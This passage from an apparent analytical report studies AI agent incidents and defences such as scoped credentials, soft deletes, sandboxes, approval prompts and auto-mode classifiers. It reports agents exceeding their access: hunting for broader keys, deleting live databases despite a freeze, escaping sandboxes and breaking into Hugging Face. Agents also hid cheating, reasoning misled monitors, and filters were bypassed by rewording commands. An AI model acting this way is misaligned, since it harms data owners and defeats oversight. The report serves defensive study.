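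Changes in the mix of failures are a little more informative than changes in the total. Al Hasan and Biswas recorded 22 cases of agents losing track of earlier instructions or facts in September 2025, then 16, 8 and 7 in the next three months, while the overall volume stayed high. More use or more press attention would tend to raise this number along with the others. Although the numbers are small, this kind of failure probably became rarer relative to the rest, perhaps because newer models could take in more text at once.

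The number of harmful events has very likely risen, but whether the average session has become more dangerous is unknown. Claude Sonnet 5.5's lower rate of harm in the rebuilt incidents gives some reason for optimism. However, people may also be giving newer agents harder jobs and more access, which could cancel out the improvement.

### Data that would settle it

Aviation has had the same problem for decades. NASA collects voluntary safety reports from aviation workers. Kumar and colleagues point out that NASA says these reports can't be used to estimate how often problems happen or whether they are increasing. Analysts can still calculate accident rates because airlines separately record how many flights they operate.

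For agents, the equivalent would be each vendor's monthly session count, broken down by model, task type, access level and whether a person approved the actions. Without that breakdown, growth in harmless sessions, such as questions about code, could hide a rising rate of deletions among agents that manage databases.

Vendors would also need to find harmful sessions without waiting for complaints. If customers agreed, vendors could check a random sample of sessions each month, using the same definition of harm every time, and compare the files and databases before and after each session. Vendors often can't see the systems that an agent changed, so hosting companies such as Railway would need to help. Hosting companies could publish how many deletions came from agents and how many of those customers asked them to undo.

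The samples would need to be large. If one session in 10,000 causes harm, a vendor would need to check about 235,000 sessions from each of two periods to have an 80% chance of detecting that the rate had doubled. That is a lot of work but possible, since Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts after its own incidents. By comparing the harm in such a sample with what users reported, researchers could also estimate the chance that a harmful session becomes public and use it to reinterpret the counts they already have.

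## Limiting an agent's access and making its actions reversible

A company can limit in advance how much damage an agent's mistake could do, even though it can't look up how often an agent will wipe its database. Controls can prevent a harmful action, limit what it affects, or undo it afterwards. At PocketOS, a token that could only manage domains would have prevented the deletion. A token for a single test project would have confined any damage to that project. If Railway had waited before erasing the volume, Crane could have reversed the deletion on Friday afternoon.

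Whether it matters more to limit an agent's access or to make its actions reversible depends on the harm. A company can't undo a leak, so its controls have to prevent it. Deletions are easier to reverse, and an undo works even if nobody predicted the agent's mistake.

### Separate test and live systems

Many applications read the address and password of their database from a setting. If that setting has different values in the test copy and on the live site, an agent can still empty the database by mistake during a test, but it will delete only made-up customer records.

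Replit adopted this separation after its agent wiped Lemkin's live data in July 2025. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced the change within 72 hours, according to SaaStr, and said it would "prevent this categorically", The Stack reports. Replit states in its current documentation that the agent cannot modify the production database. The agent can read live data only through a read replica, an up-to-date copy that doesn't accept changes. This arrangement would probably have protected Lemkin's records even though the agent ignored the freeze.

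The agent can still affect live data indirectly. It can change the structure of the development database, for example by removing a column, and Replit applies such changes to the live database when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user try them on a temporary copy, and waits for approval. Even so, if the agent renames a column and the user doesn't confirm that it is a rename, the data in that column is lost.

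Separation also means that the owner has to pay for two databases and keep them in sync. One Replit user called the separation "a little annoying" in the forum thread *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync* and asked how to go back. Others suggested connecting the live app to the development database, or having the agent write a script that pushes development data into production. Either would give the agent a way to damage live data again.

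Under Replit's older system, copying an app also copied its database address, so the original, the copy and their published versions could all share one database. Replit did not shut down these shared databases until 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin's loss.

Separating the projects could also have saved Grigorev's course platform. If the new project had used its own AWS account and key, AWS would have blocked Terraform from deleting the old project's database, whichever state file Terraform was reading.

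### Narrow and short-lived keys

Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access its task needs. An access token can be limited by where it works or by what it can do. Railway's tokens differ mainly in where they work. Abdelwahab lists tokens for a whole account, for one workspace (a team's shared area) and for one project. The owner can limit a project token to a single environment, such as staging. DigitalOcean, another cloud company, also lets customers choose what a token can do. Its *Scopes for API Tokens* lists separate rights to read, create, update and delete.

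This difference matters in the PocketOS case, where Crane had created the token to manage web domains. If those domains belonged to the live site, a token limited to the live project might still have been able to delete that project's volume. Railway's narrower tokens would then have protected other projects but not this database.

Railway still doesn't offer its customers read-only tokens. In August 2026, a customer posting as dimau asked for one on Railway's forum, worried that an agent might delete live data (*Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*). The accepted answer said that Railway had none and suggested written instructions telling the agent to ask first. PocketOS had also relied on written instructions.

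Snowflake, which hosts companies' data, lets administrators limit what agents can do when they use an employee's login. An agent gets only the permissions that both the limit and the employee's role allow. The limit applies only while an agent is active, according to Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents (General availability)* (2026), so employees keep their full access when they work themselves. A similar limit at Amazon might have stopped Kiro from using an engineer's overly broad role. But such a limit works only if the system can detect that an agent is acting, and Railway's API treated the PocketOS agent's request like any other.

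Keys can also expire. When a customer connects an agent to Railway by signing in through a browser, each access token lasts at most an hour, according to Railway's authentication guide. If the PocketOS token had expired, the agent could not have used it, although an agent can easily delete data within an hour.

Abdelwahab recommends this sign-in route because it leaves no tokens on the user's disk and gives the agent a fixed set of tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue." That claim is too strong, because an agent can still misuse a tool it is allowed to use or search the disk for an older key.

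Tokens with narrow permissions take work to set up, because someone has to list what each job needs, and a missing permission can stop the job halfway. An agent that gets stuck may look for another token, as the PocketOS agent did, so a company that issues narrow tokens should also find and cancel its broad ones.

### Isolated workspaces

A sandbox could have stopped the agent that erased a user's home folder by limiting its access to the project folder. But it wouldn't have protected the file ".env.old", which was inside the folder the agents were tidying.

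Sandboxes also interfere with agents' work. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports of sandboxes that didn't suit the task, including some that blocked tests, builds or access to graphics chips. The harness then offered to rerun the failed command outside the sandbox, and repeated offers led users to turn the sandbox off altogether.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes apart from the real files until the user accepts them. It also takes snapshots so the agent can see what each command changed and restore an earlier state. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, and agents noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes looked like part of the job, but the user could still reject them.

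On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time both with and without YoloFS, and they interrupted the user less often with it. These results are promising, but the test was small and was run by the system's designers. YoloFS covers only files on the user's machine, so it couldn't have reversed the deletion at Railway. It also relies on the user to notice a bad change before accepting it.

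Isolation has to cover shared services too. OpenAI's agents escaped from their sandboxes through the package service that all the sandboxes used, so Wang and colleagues advise keeping shared services out of sandboxes, though agents might then lack software they need unless somebody installs it beforehand.

### Backups that the agent cannot reach

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends keeping the means of recovery outside the "failure domain", which is everything a single fault can destroy at once. PocketOS's usual backups were inside the failure domain because deleting the volume also removed them from view. A copy at another company would have been outside it if the key to the copy wasn't on the same laptop.

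Such a backup doesn't prevent an outage, and it doesn't include anything that changed since the last copy. A company that backs up every night can lose almost a day of bookings. It must also pay for the storage and protect a second set of customer records. Those drawbacks are modest compared with PocketOS's lost weekend. The company should also practise restoring the copy, since an untested backup may fail when it is needed, as TV4 says happened with its television season.

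### Soft delete at Railway

A soft delete lets the owner restore data for a set period before it is erased. Before the PocketOS incident, Railway offered soft deletes on its dashboard but not through its API. When an owner deleted a volume on the dashboard, Railway emailed them a link to restore it within 48 hours, as a Railway employee explained to antjanlaban.

Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that deletions through the API now wait 48 hours too. Abdelwahab adds that Railway delays deleting the backups.

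If an agent sent the PocketOS request today, Railway would still accept the token and the command, and the application would presumably still lose its database for a while. But Crane, who noticed the loss almost at once, could restore the database himself instead of waiting two days. The harm would be much smaller, even if the agent were just as reckless and the token just as broad.

Forty-eight hours is rather short, though. If an agent deletes a rarely used volume at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the period ends at 6 p.m. on Sunday, and an owner who notices at 9 a.m. on Monday is 15 hours too late. Replit keeps a removed production database for seven days, although the owner has to ask its support staff to recover it.

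Keeping deleted data takes up space. One Railway customer deleted a service and then couldn't install a new copy, because the old volume still counted towards the customer's storage limit. According to the reply in *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, customers could not force the deletion early. The delay is inconvenient, but a "delete now" command in the API would let an agent skip it. Railway could require a person to sign in separately to use such a command, or it could instead stop counting deleted volumes towards the limit.

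Recovery can also fail. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), a customer tried to recover a volume that the team had deleted by accident. The customer reattached it to a service but couldn't open its files, and it stayed scheduled for deletion. The volume held only development data. A company would benefit from deleting a test volume and trying to recover it before an emergency.

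Railway's change also covers only the removal of a volume. An agent that empties the tables inside a database, as Replit's agent did, leaves the volume in place and doesn't trigger the delay. Recovering those records requires a point-in-time restore, which returns the database to an earlier state. Replit offers this for live databases, with seven days of history on its Core plan (*Data recovery*).

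An agent's user can't add an undo function to a system that someone else controls. In August 2026 an AI assistant booked gym classes in Australia further ahead than the rules allowed and took another customer off a waiting list. The assistant couldn't reverse the removal, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber-intelligence agency. Only the gym or the maker of its booking software could have made the removal reversible.

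### Why a rule in the prompt is weaker

A written rule doesn't remove an agent's ability to do what the rule forbids, as Jarmak points out about warnings in prompts. Agents have ignored such rules, as they did with Lemkin's freeze, and the harness has lost them, as it did in the incident with Yue's inbox.

Wang and colleagues partially rebuilt the Hugging Face break-in, including a message board where agents that lacked a key could ask for it. When they told the agents not to message other workers, 39 of the 50 agents without a key posted anyway. The instructions in this run also included a sentence about scoring that the original reports don't mention, which may have put more pressure on the agents. Even so, a sandbox with no connection to the board would have prevented all 50 from posting.

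Limits that the harness enforces are stronger than written rules, but many have gaps. Harnesses often control their own file tools closely but let the agent bypass those controls through the command line. Zhong and colleagues found this problem in 77 reports. For example, when the harness blocked an agent from reading a file with the built-in tool, the agent could still print it with the command "cat".

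Another 52 reports involved filters that evaluated a command by its text. A filter that blocks "rm", the usual command for deleting files, still allows "unlink", "find -delete" or a line of Python that does the same thing. A limit in the database or operating system avoids this weakness because it applies to what the command does. If an account has no permission to delete a table, the database rejects the request however the agent words it.

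SaaStr wanted an enforced code freeze, which doesn't quite exist. Replit responded with a planning mode in which users can talk to the agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr welcomed this but doubted that it would enforce a freeze, presumably because the agent could make changes again as soon as somebody left the mode. A freeze that only the account's owner could lift, with a separate login, would come closer to what SaaStr wanted.

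Written rules are still useful for things that permissions can't express, such as "don't email a customer who has complained", and they take almost no effort to write. But a company shouldn't rely on a written rule where a mistake would be hard to undo.

### Defences in the rebuilt incidents

Wang and colleagues tested defences in about half of their rebuilt incidents. These were defences that the original reports described or that vendors had introduced as fixes. In some cases they also wrote an adaptive version of the incident, designed to get around the defence. The table shows the combined results for all five models.

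| Defence | Harmful sessions | Harmful sessions in the adaptive version |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Checks on tools, such as lists of permitted actions, narrow credentials and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |

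Data-flow tracking follows data through an agent's work so that software can block an action that would send the data to the wrong place. It is suited to defending against leaks and prompt injection. It would probably do less to stop an agent from deleting the wrong database, because deletion doesn't send data anywhere.

The checks on tools failed mostly when they matched the form of an action and the adaptive version changed only that form. One check relied on robots.txt, a file listing the pages on a website that automated programs should leave alone. Wang and colleagues moved the data to a page that the file didn't list, and GPT-5.6-luna fetched it in all three sessions. The 28% figure is weak evidence against narrow credentials, because the category also includes lists of permitted and forbidden actions, which are much easier to get around.

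Requiring confirmation prevented all the harm but also blocked a lot of the work. GPT-5.6-luna completed its task in 7 of 27 sessions with confirmation (26%) and in 94 of 234 without any defence (40%). The two groups covered different numbers of rebuilds, so harder tasks may explain some of the gap. Data-flow tracking let most tasks finish.

The simulated user also makes confirmation look more effective than it would be in an office. This user approved only actions that the task had asked for and, unlike the people who approve agents' requests, didn't get tired or hurried. A real user can let a harmful command through, as Grigorev did.

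Observing no harm in 135 sessions is compatible with a true rate of harm of up to about 3%, by the same formula as before. Each model had only 27 sessions, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 12% for that model. Wang and colleagues also mostly tested each defence on the incident that had inspired it. This shows that the defence deals with a known danger, but a company also has to worry about dangers that nobody has reported yet. The risk in a real product may also be higher or lower than in their simulated environments.

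### Warnings that name the danger

Wang and colleagues also tested whether agents would behave better when warned about the danger. For each model, they picked 7 to 11 rebuilds where it had usually caused harm, then changed one thing at a time. The ranges cover the five models.

| Change | Sessions with harm |
|---|---|
| None | 85% to 98% |
| A note of the same length that doesn't mention the hazard | 83% to 98% |
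| The user's message repeats the rule | 67% to 80% |
| A safe way to do the job exists, but the task doesn't mention it | 67% to 100% |
| A note that states the hazard but not its consequence | 58% to 82% |
| The task names the safe way | 17% to 60% |
| A note that states the hazard and its consequence | 2% to 62% |

The notes appeared after each tool output. In the Replit rebuild, the most effective one stated that the tests would drop the production database. With such notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions. The equally long note that left out the hazard had almost no effect, so the improvement didn't come just from interrupting the agents.

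Agents often already had the facts but didn't infer the consequences. Wang and colleagues had another model read 164 harmful sessions with Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Before acting, the agent had read something that revealed the hazard in 64 of the sessions, but it didn't mention the hazard in its own text in any of the 164. This may be why stating the consequence helped.

Warnings work less well with some models. When Wang and colleagues replayed harmful steps, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash accounted for 37 of the 42 sessions in which the agent had seen the hazard and kept acting. Even a warning just before the step didn't reliably stop either model. A 62% rate after a clear warning is also far too high for a live database, even though it comes from rebuilds chosen because the model usually failed them.

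Whoever writes the warning also has to know about the hazard. Researchers rebuilding a famous accident do, but most companies don't. Hosting companies are better placed to warn agents. Railway's API documentation already warned that the command "will permanently delete the volume and all its data", but an agent sees that only if it opens the page. Railway could instead answer the first deletion request with a warning that the volume holds a live database, and delete the volume only after a second request. This would add a step and might break some customers' older scripts.

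### What governments advise

Six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) on 1 May 2026. They tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task is worth doing at all before handing it to an agent.

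In one example, an agent installs security patches and can write to any file on the company's devices. A malicious employee asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs, which could have shown what an intruder did. An agent that could write only to the folders it patches could not have deleted them, no matter who asked.

The agencies also warn against checking permissions only when an agent starts. An attacker who later takes over one of the agent's tools could use an approval that should have expired. Checking permissions at every action prevents this, but the systems involved must support such checks.

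The advice to limit agents' access is better than the advice to sort their tasks by risk. The PocketOS agent was doing a routine job in a test environment, and a company that judged risk by task alone would probably have approved it. The job became dangerous because the agent had access to a key to live data.

In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the main points, advising organisations to start with low-risk uses, keep permissions to the minimum and have people approve high-impact actions. After the gym booking in August, it gave individuals similar advice.

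The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on more detailed guidance but has made little progress on agents. It plans to adapt SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, to several kinds of AI system, including single agents and groups of agents. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, lists a concept paper from August 2025 and an outline from January 2026 that covers only predictive AI. The main change since then is the project's new name, which NIST adopted in October after an executive order required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

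## Approval, ownership and monitoring inside organisations

A token with narrow permissions or a delayed deletion protects a company only if somebody sets it up and keeps it in place. According to Crane, nobody at PocketOS knew what its token could do. Organisational controls are decisions about who may deploy an agent, who is responsible for it, who approves its risky actions and who monitors it. They cost little compared with rebuilding a system, but they rely on busy people following a policy.

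### Ownership, review and records

A register of agents lists every agent a company runs. A useful entry would name the owner, the agent's job, the systems it can reach, the keys it holds and the way to switch it off. When an engineer leaves, the register shows which agents need a new owner. Whoever writes the entry also has to look up what each key can do. A register of agents might not have protected PocketOS, because Crane had created the token to manage domains and probably wouldn't have listed it under an agent. A register of keys would have been more likely to catch it.

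Jarmak argues that companies should assign responsibility for an agent only to people who can control it. An owner who can't cut off the agent's access can only be blamed after an incident.

Registers also miss the agents that staff start on their own. A developer can run a coding agent on a laptop within minutes, and most of the screenshot leaks that Glow found went through employees' own GitHub accounts. A company would probably find more of these agents by checking who pays for model access and who requests keys than by asking people to fill in a form.

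Ian Pay, head of data analytics and tech at the accountants' professional body ICAEW, suggests thinking of agents in similar terms to employees, with line managers, segregation of duties and even performance reviews. He also warns, in ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), against simply copying the way companies manage people. Segregation of duties, which for example stops whoever requests a payment from also approving it, works well for agents, since an agent that writes a change shouldn't be the one to approve it. Performance reviews suit agents less well, since Yue's agent had managed a test inbox for weeks before it started deleting real emails. Jarmak proposes a stricter approach, in which a company should widen an agent's authority for one class of action at a time and give no credit for a good record in other classes.

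In change review, a second engineer reads a change before it goes live. An agent's code can go through the same review as everyone else's, but no reviewer sees the commands that the agent runs directly on a live system. The command "terraform destroy" removed Grigorev's course platform without anyone changing a line of code. A company could instead let agents only propose changes to infrastructure, and have a separate program make them after a person has read the list of what will be deleted. This takes reviewers' time, which Jarmak points out was already scarce at large companies before agents began producing changes.

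An activity log should record each command, its result, the key it used and who approved it, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit it. If something goes wrong, the log gives the owner better evidence than the agent's own account. The log can also contain passwords that the agent has read, so the company has to restrict who can open it. *Company Database Deleted by AI Agent* (Alger, 2026) quotes Nicole Carignan of the security company Darktrace, who wants complete records of what agents do but concedes that they only explain a failure after it has happened.

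Watching an agent live doesn't necessarily prevent damage. ICAEW writes that Crane was monitoring the agent when it deleted PocketOS's data and could do nothing about it. This is plausible, since the deletion took nine seconds. To prevent such a loss, a monitor has to hold a dangerous action before it runs.

The last practice is a rehearsed plan for stopping an agent and restoring data. It should list which keys to cancel, whom to call at the hosting company and where the backups are. Yue, Grigorev and Crane each had to work this out during an emergency. Jarmak treats recovery as something to measure, by interrupting jobs on purpose and checking what happens next. A small company could run a simpler test in an afternoon by cancelling the agent's key, restoring last night's backup to a spare server and timing it.

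### One risky request

Suppose a company like PocketOS had adopted all of these practices, and its agent hit the same credential mismatch. The register would list the agent's job as work on staging and an engineer as its owner.

The agent starts searching through files for another key. The harness should block this, because nobody gave the agent that access. If the harness misses the search, the agent may find a key and ask to delete a volume. The company lists volume deletion as irreversible, so the harness holds the request and asks the owner.

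The request contains only a command and a string of letters and numbers. An owner who saw nothing else might well approve it as staging cleanup. Something has to look up the string and show the owner that the volume belongs to production, that an application wrote to it a minute ago, and that no person asked for its deletion. An owner who saw this would almost certainly refuse, and could then cancel the token and use the log to find out where it came from.

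The owner's refusal also has to stop the deletion. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while leaving the action possible, from a gate, which changes what can happen next. If the agent still holds the token and can reach Railway from the command line, the owner's refusal is only advisory. The gate would need to be somewhere the agent can't bypass, such as at Railway. If the owner approves the request by mistake, the company needs its recovery plan. Railway has since added a 48-hour delay, which would give the company time to use the plan.

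John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo told Alger that PocketOS "consciously chose a high risk path" and asked why else it would put an agent in charge of a production database. By Crane's account, PocketOS had not put the agent in charge of one, so a manager would probably have approved the agent's deployment.

### Approval by habit

The case for human approval is that a person may know things the agent doesn't, such as that customers will need a database the next morning, and can be held accountable for the decision. People also object when they have something to judge. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

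Users reject only 3% of requests to approve a single action. Most commands are harmless, so this low rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

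They caught the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. They blocked it about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it was about to replace most of these prompts with software. The testers also had little at stake, since the code wasn't theirs, and an engineer responsible for a live database would presumably read more carefully. But Anthropic's usage figures suggest that real users are tired of the prompts too. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode Grigorev was using, which skips permission checks. About 62% of users have used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands.

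One response is to ask for approval only before irreversible actions. This seems right, and Jarmak recommends always requiring approval for some actions, however well an agent has performed. But asking less often is unlikely to be enough, because even the testers who had seen few prompts missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. The prompt for a deletion should also look different from other prompts and show what the user would lose.

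Somebody also has to know which actions are irreversible. At Railway, whether an action could be undone used to depend on whether the request came through the website or the API. People can still get a rare, important decision wrong, as Grigorev did with "terraform destroy".

### Letting a classifier screen the rest

The other response is to use software to select which actions need a person's approval. Auto mode in Claude Code uses a classifier, a model that labels each proposed action "allow" or "block". Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026.

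Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Claude Code checks an agent's actions. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits to files inside the project go ahead without a check. Everything else goes to a classifier, which starts with a fast yes-or-no filter that leans towards blocking. If the filter flags the action, the classifier reasons through the case before deciding. A blocked agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code brings in the user.

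The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. This precaution is sensible, given that Claude Mythos 5's reasoning misled Anthropic's other monitors about the model's attack.

The fast filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. At that rate, a job with 50 such actions would have about four false alarms. The second look cut the false alarm rate to 0.4%, but it raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

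Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number". It comes from 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what an employee wanted, a sample so small that the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history.

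Other tests produced very different miss rates:

| What the classifier had to catch | Share it missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 invented attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Attacks written by Apollo Research, a safety company, after Anthropic's fixes | 7% |
| The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
| 52 real cases of agents overreaching | 17% |
| Risky actions in 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios | 81% |

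The last figure comes from an outside stress test in April 2026, described in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* The test covered running and maintaining software, and it used requests chosen because they left unclear what the user had permitted. The figure is weak evidence of how often auto mode fails in ordinary use, and Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since. But agents make the most mistakes on vague requests, so the result is more relevant than one from a test full of obvious attacks.

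The stress test also found that many risky actions reached the system through edits to project files, which auto mode doesn't check. Anthropic exempts these edits because users can review them through version control. That works for code but not for files that programmers usually keep out of version control, such as a file of passwords, and overwriting was the most common harm in the reports Zhong and colleagues collected.

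The classifier still did far better than the testers on the same commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that it had allowed. Adding the testers' judgement would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. A careful engineer would add more. Anthropic accepts that somebody who already reviews every action carefully may be worse off with auto mode, and recommends that people keep reviewing high-stakes changes to production themselves.

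Evidence from real use points the same way but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Users chose their own mode, though, and those doing riskier work may have chosen manual approval.

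Anthropic also commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode, but this is hardly evidence for the classifier, because only 0.09% succeeded with the permission checks off. The same test is better evidence for OpenAI's equivalent, an automatic reviewer. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with the reviewer on.

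Auto mode would probably have helped at PocketOS, since Anthropic says it should block an agent from searching for other tokens after a login error. It might have helped Grigorev less, because he had agreed to the deletion. The classifier also doesn't see the results of commands, so it would have had trouble noticing that the old state file had replaced the new one.

### What the laboratories changed

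In the case of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI staff had seen warning signs, but the people who restarted the tests didn't know what they meant. OpenAI's new monitoring of its models' written reasoning will help only if an alarm reaches somebody who understands it and can stop the run. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are also taking steps such as releasing models to selected partners first, slowing some releases and pausing some training.

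Anthropic says it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each team had to meet set criteria before returning to product work. The effort began in April, months before Anthropic knew that its models had broken into anyone's systems. Anthropic admits that the work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it began searching its records. Before restarting them, it built a classifier that looks for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Previously, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

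Anthropic later tested its safeguards on the recorded break-ins. It reported in September that the live monitors reliably caught the behaviour and that auto mode would have blocked two of the three main incidents. The results are encouraging, but Anthropic built the live monitors after the incidents and knew what they had to catch.

It also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with weakened cyber safeguards to commit to stricter terms. Under these terms, partners should test in a sealed environment by default and check that it is sealed before each evaluation. They should first have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that each exercise has a solution, since an agent whose target is offline may look elsewhere, as the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 did. Prompts should include the instruction "You should not access the internet" instead of the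 old claim that the model had no access, because the instruction remains clear even if a connection is open by mistake.

Anthropic's reviewers had a similar problem to the testers who approved dangerous commands. Automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, some of which rewarded cheating, but human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false alarms, so the environments affected stayed in use longer. Anthropic is now making flags harder to dismiss.

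Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations in October, after finding that Claude had submitted real forms and got around restrictions on websites, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) describes a narrower change that restricted some types of access during testing. Either version would prevent a test from sending another false tip to the police, but it would also make it harder to learn how a model behaves on the real web before customers use it there. A restriction on evaluations also doesn't cover Anthropic staff's own use of Claude, during which some of the unintended actions happened.

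## Disclosure, outside investigation and liability

Approval prompts and monitoring are internal controls. When a company's agent harms someone else, the company also has to decide whether to tell them, whether to let outsiders check its account, and whether to pay for the damage. It can do one of these without doing the others. OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in a day after identifying it, but it chose which dates outside investigators could examine, and it rejects a lawsuit over the incident.

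### How long the victims waited

A developer first has to discover what its agent did, and only then can it tell anyone. The table separates the two delays.

| Case | From the agent's action to the developer's discovery | From discovery to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 10 days | 1 day |
| Anthropic's July report | At least 12 weeks for the earliest incident | 3 or 4 days for the two organisations it could reach |
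| Australian Medicare portal | About 8 weeks | About 4 weeks |

In the Philadelphia case, the two delays together came to 81 days.

Most of the delay in telling Australia about the Medicare portal came before the developer knew of the problem, so a legal deadline that starts at discovery would have had a limited effect. With a 15-day limit, Australia would have heard after roughly 73 days instead of 84. Better monitoring could have shortened the delay by up to eight weeks.

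A delay in disclosure can harm even a victim that has noticed the intrusion, because investigators who don't know that the attacker is a runaway test may spend days looking for a criminal. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

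A prompt notice can also be incomplete. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) noted in a letter to OpenAI that the company first disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July and added on 28 July that its models had compromised accounts on other platforms. In September Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI about nearly 20,000 posts that researchers had found on an abandoned German website, written by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers suggest that OpenAI knew by June and cut off the agents' access to the site. Blumenthal relies on other people's findings and phrases much of this as questions. But if the researchers are right, OpenAI knew that agents were misusing an outsider's website weeks before the Hugging Face break-in and didn't say so publicly.

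### What the law makes developers report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law covers four kinds:

1. Somebody gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
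2. A catastrophic risk comes true, which broadly means that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

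The PocketOS deletion falls outside all four. Nobody was hurt, losing a weekend of car rentals cost far less than $1 billion, and the agent didn't deceive Anthropic, which made the model. The deletions at Replit and DataTalks.Club fall outside them for the same reasons.

The Hugging Face break-in doesn't meet the first three criteria but might meet the fourth. The agents tried to hide their cheating, and METR found small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The exception for tests probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking rather than their honesty. OpenAI could still argue that cheating on a benchmark doesn't show a higher risk of catastrophe. The wording allows that reading, but the case that the break-in does show a higher risk seems stronger, because hundreds of agents attacked a real company while trying to hide what they were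 doing.

New York's RAISE Act shortens the deadline to 72 hours from 1 January 2027. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Act's final text largely follows California's definition, so PocketOS would fall outside this law too.

The shorter deadline could matter in a case like OpenAI's. The company opened a security investigation on 5 July, after its agents' activity crashed an internal service. If it had recognised a reportable incident that day, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 8 July, two days before an agent found the Hugging Face credentials. A 15-day deadline would have expired on 20 July, when the break-in was over. But a deadline only helps if the company recognises the incident, and the staff who investigated the crash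 didn't understand what the agents' messages meant.

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, to include serious harm to property as well as death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The general 15-day reporting deadline applies only to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Coding agents aren't normally high-risk, so the PocketOS incident falls outside this rule as well.

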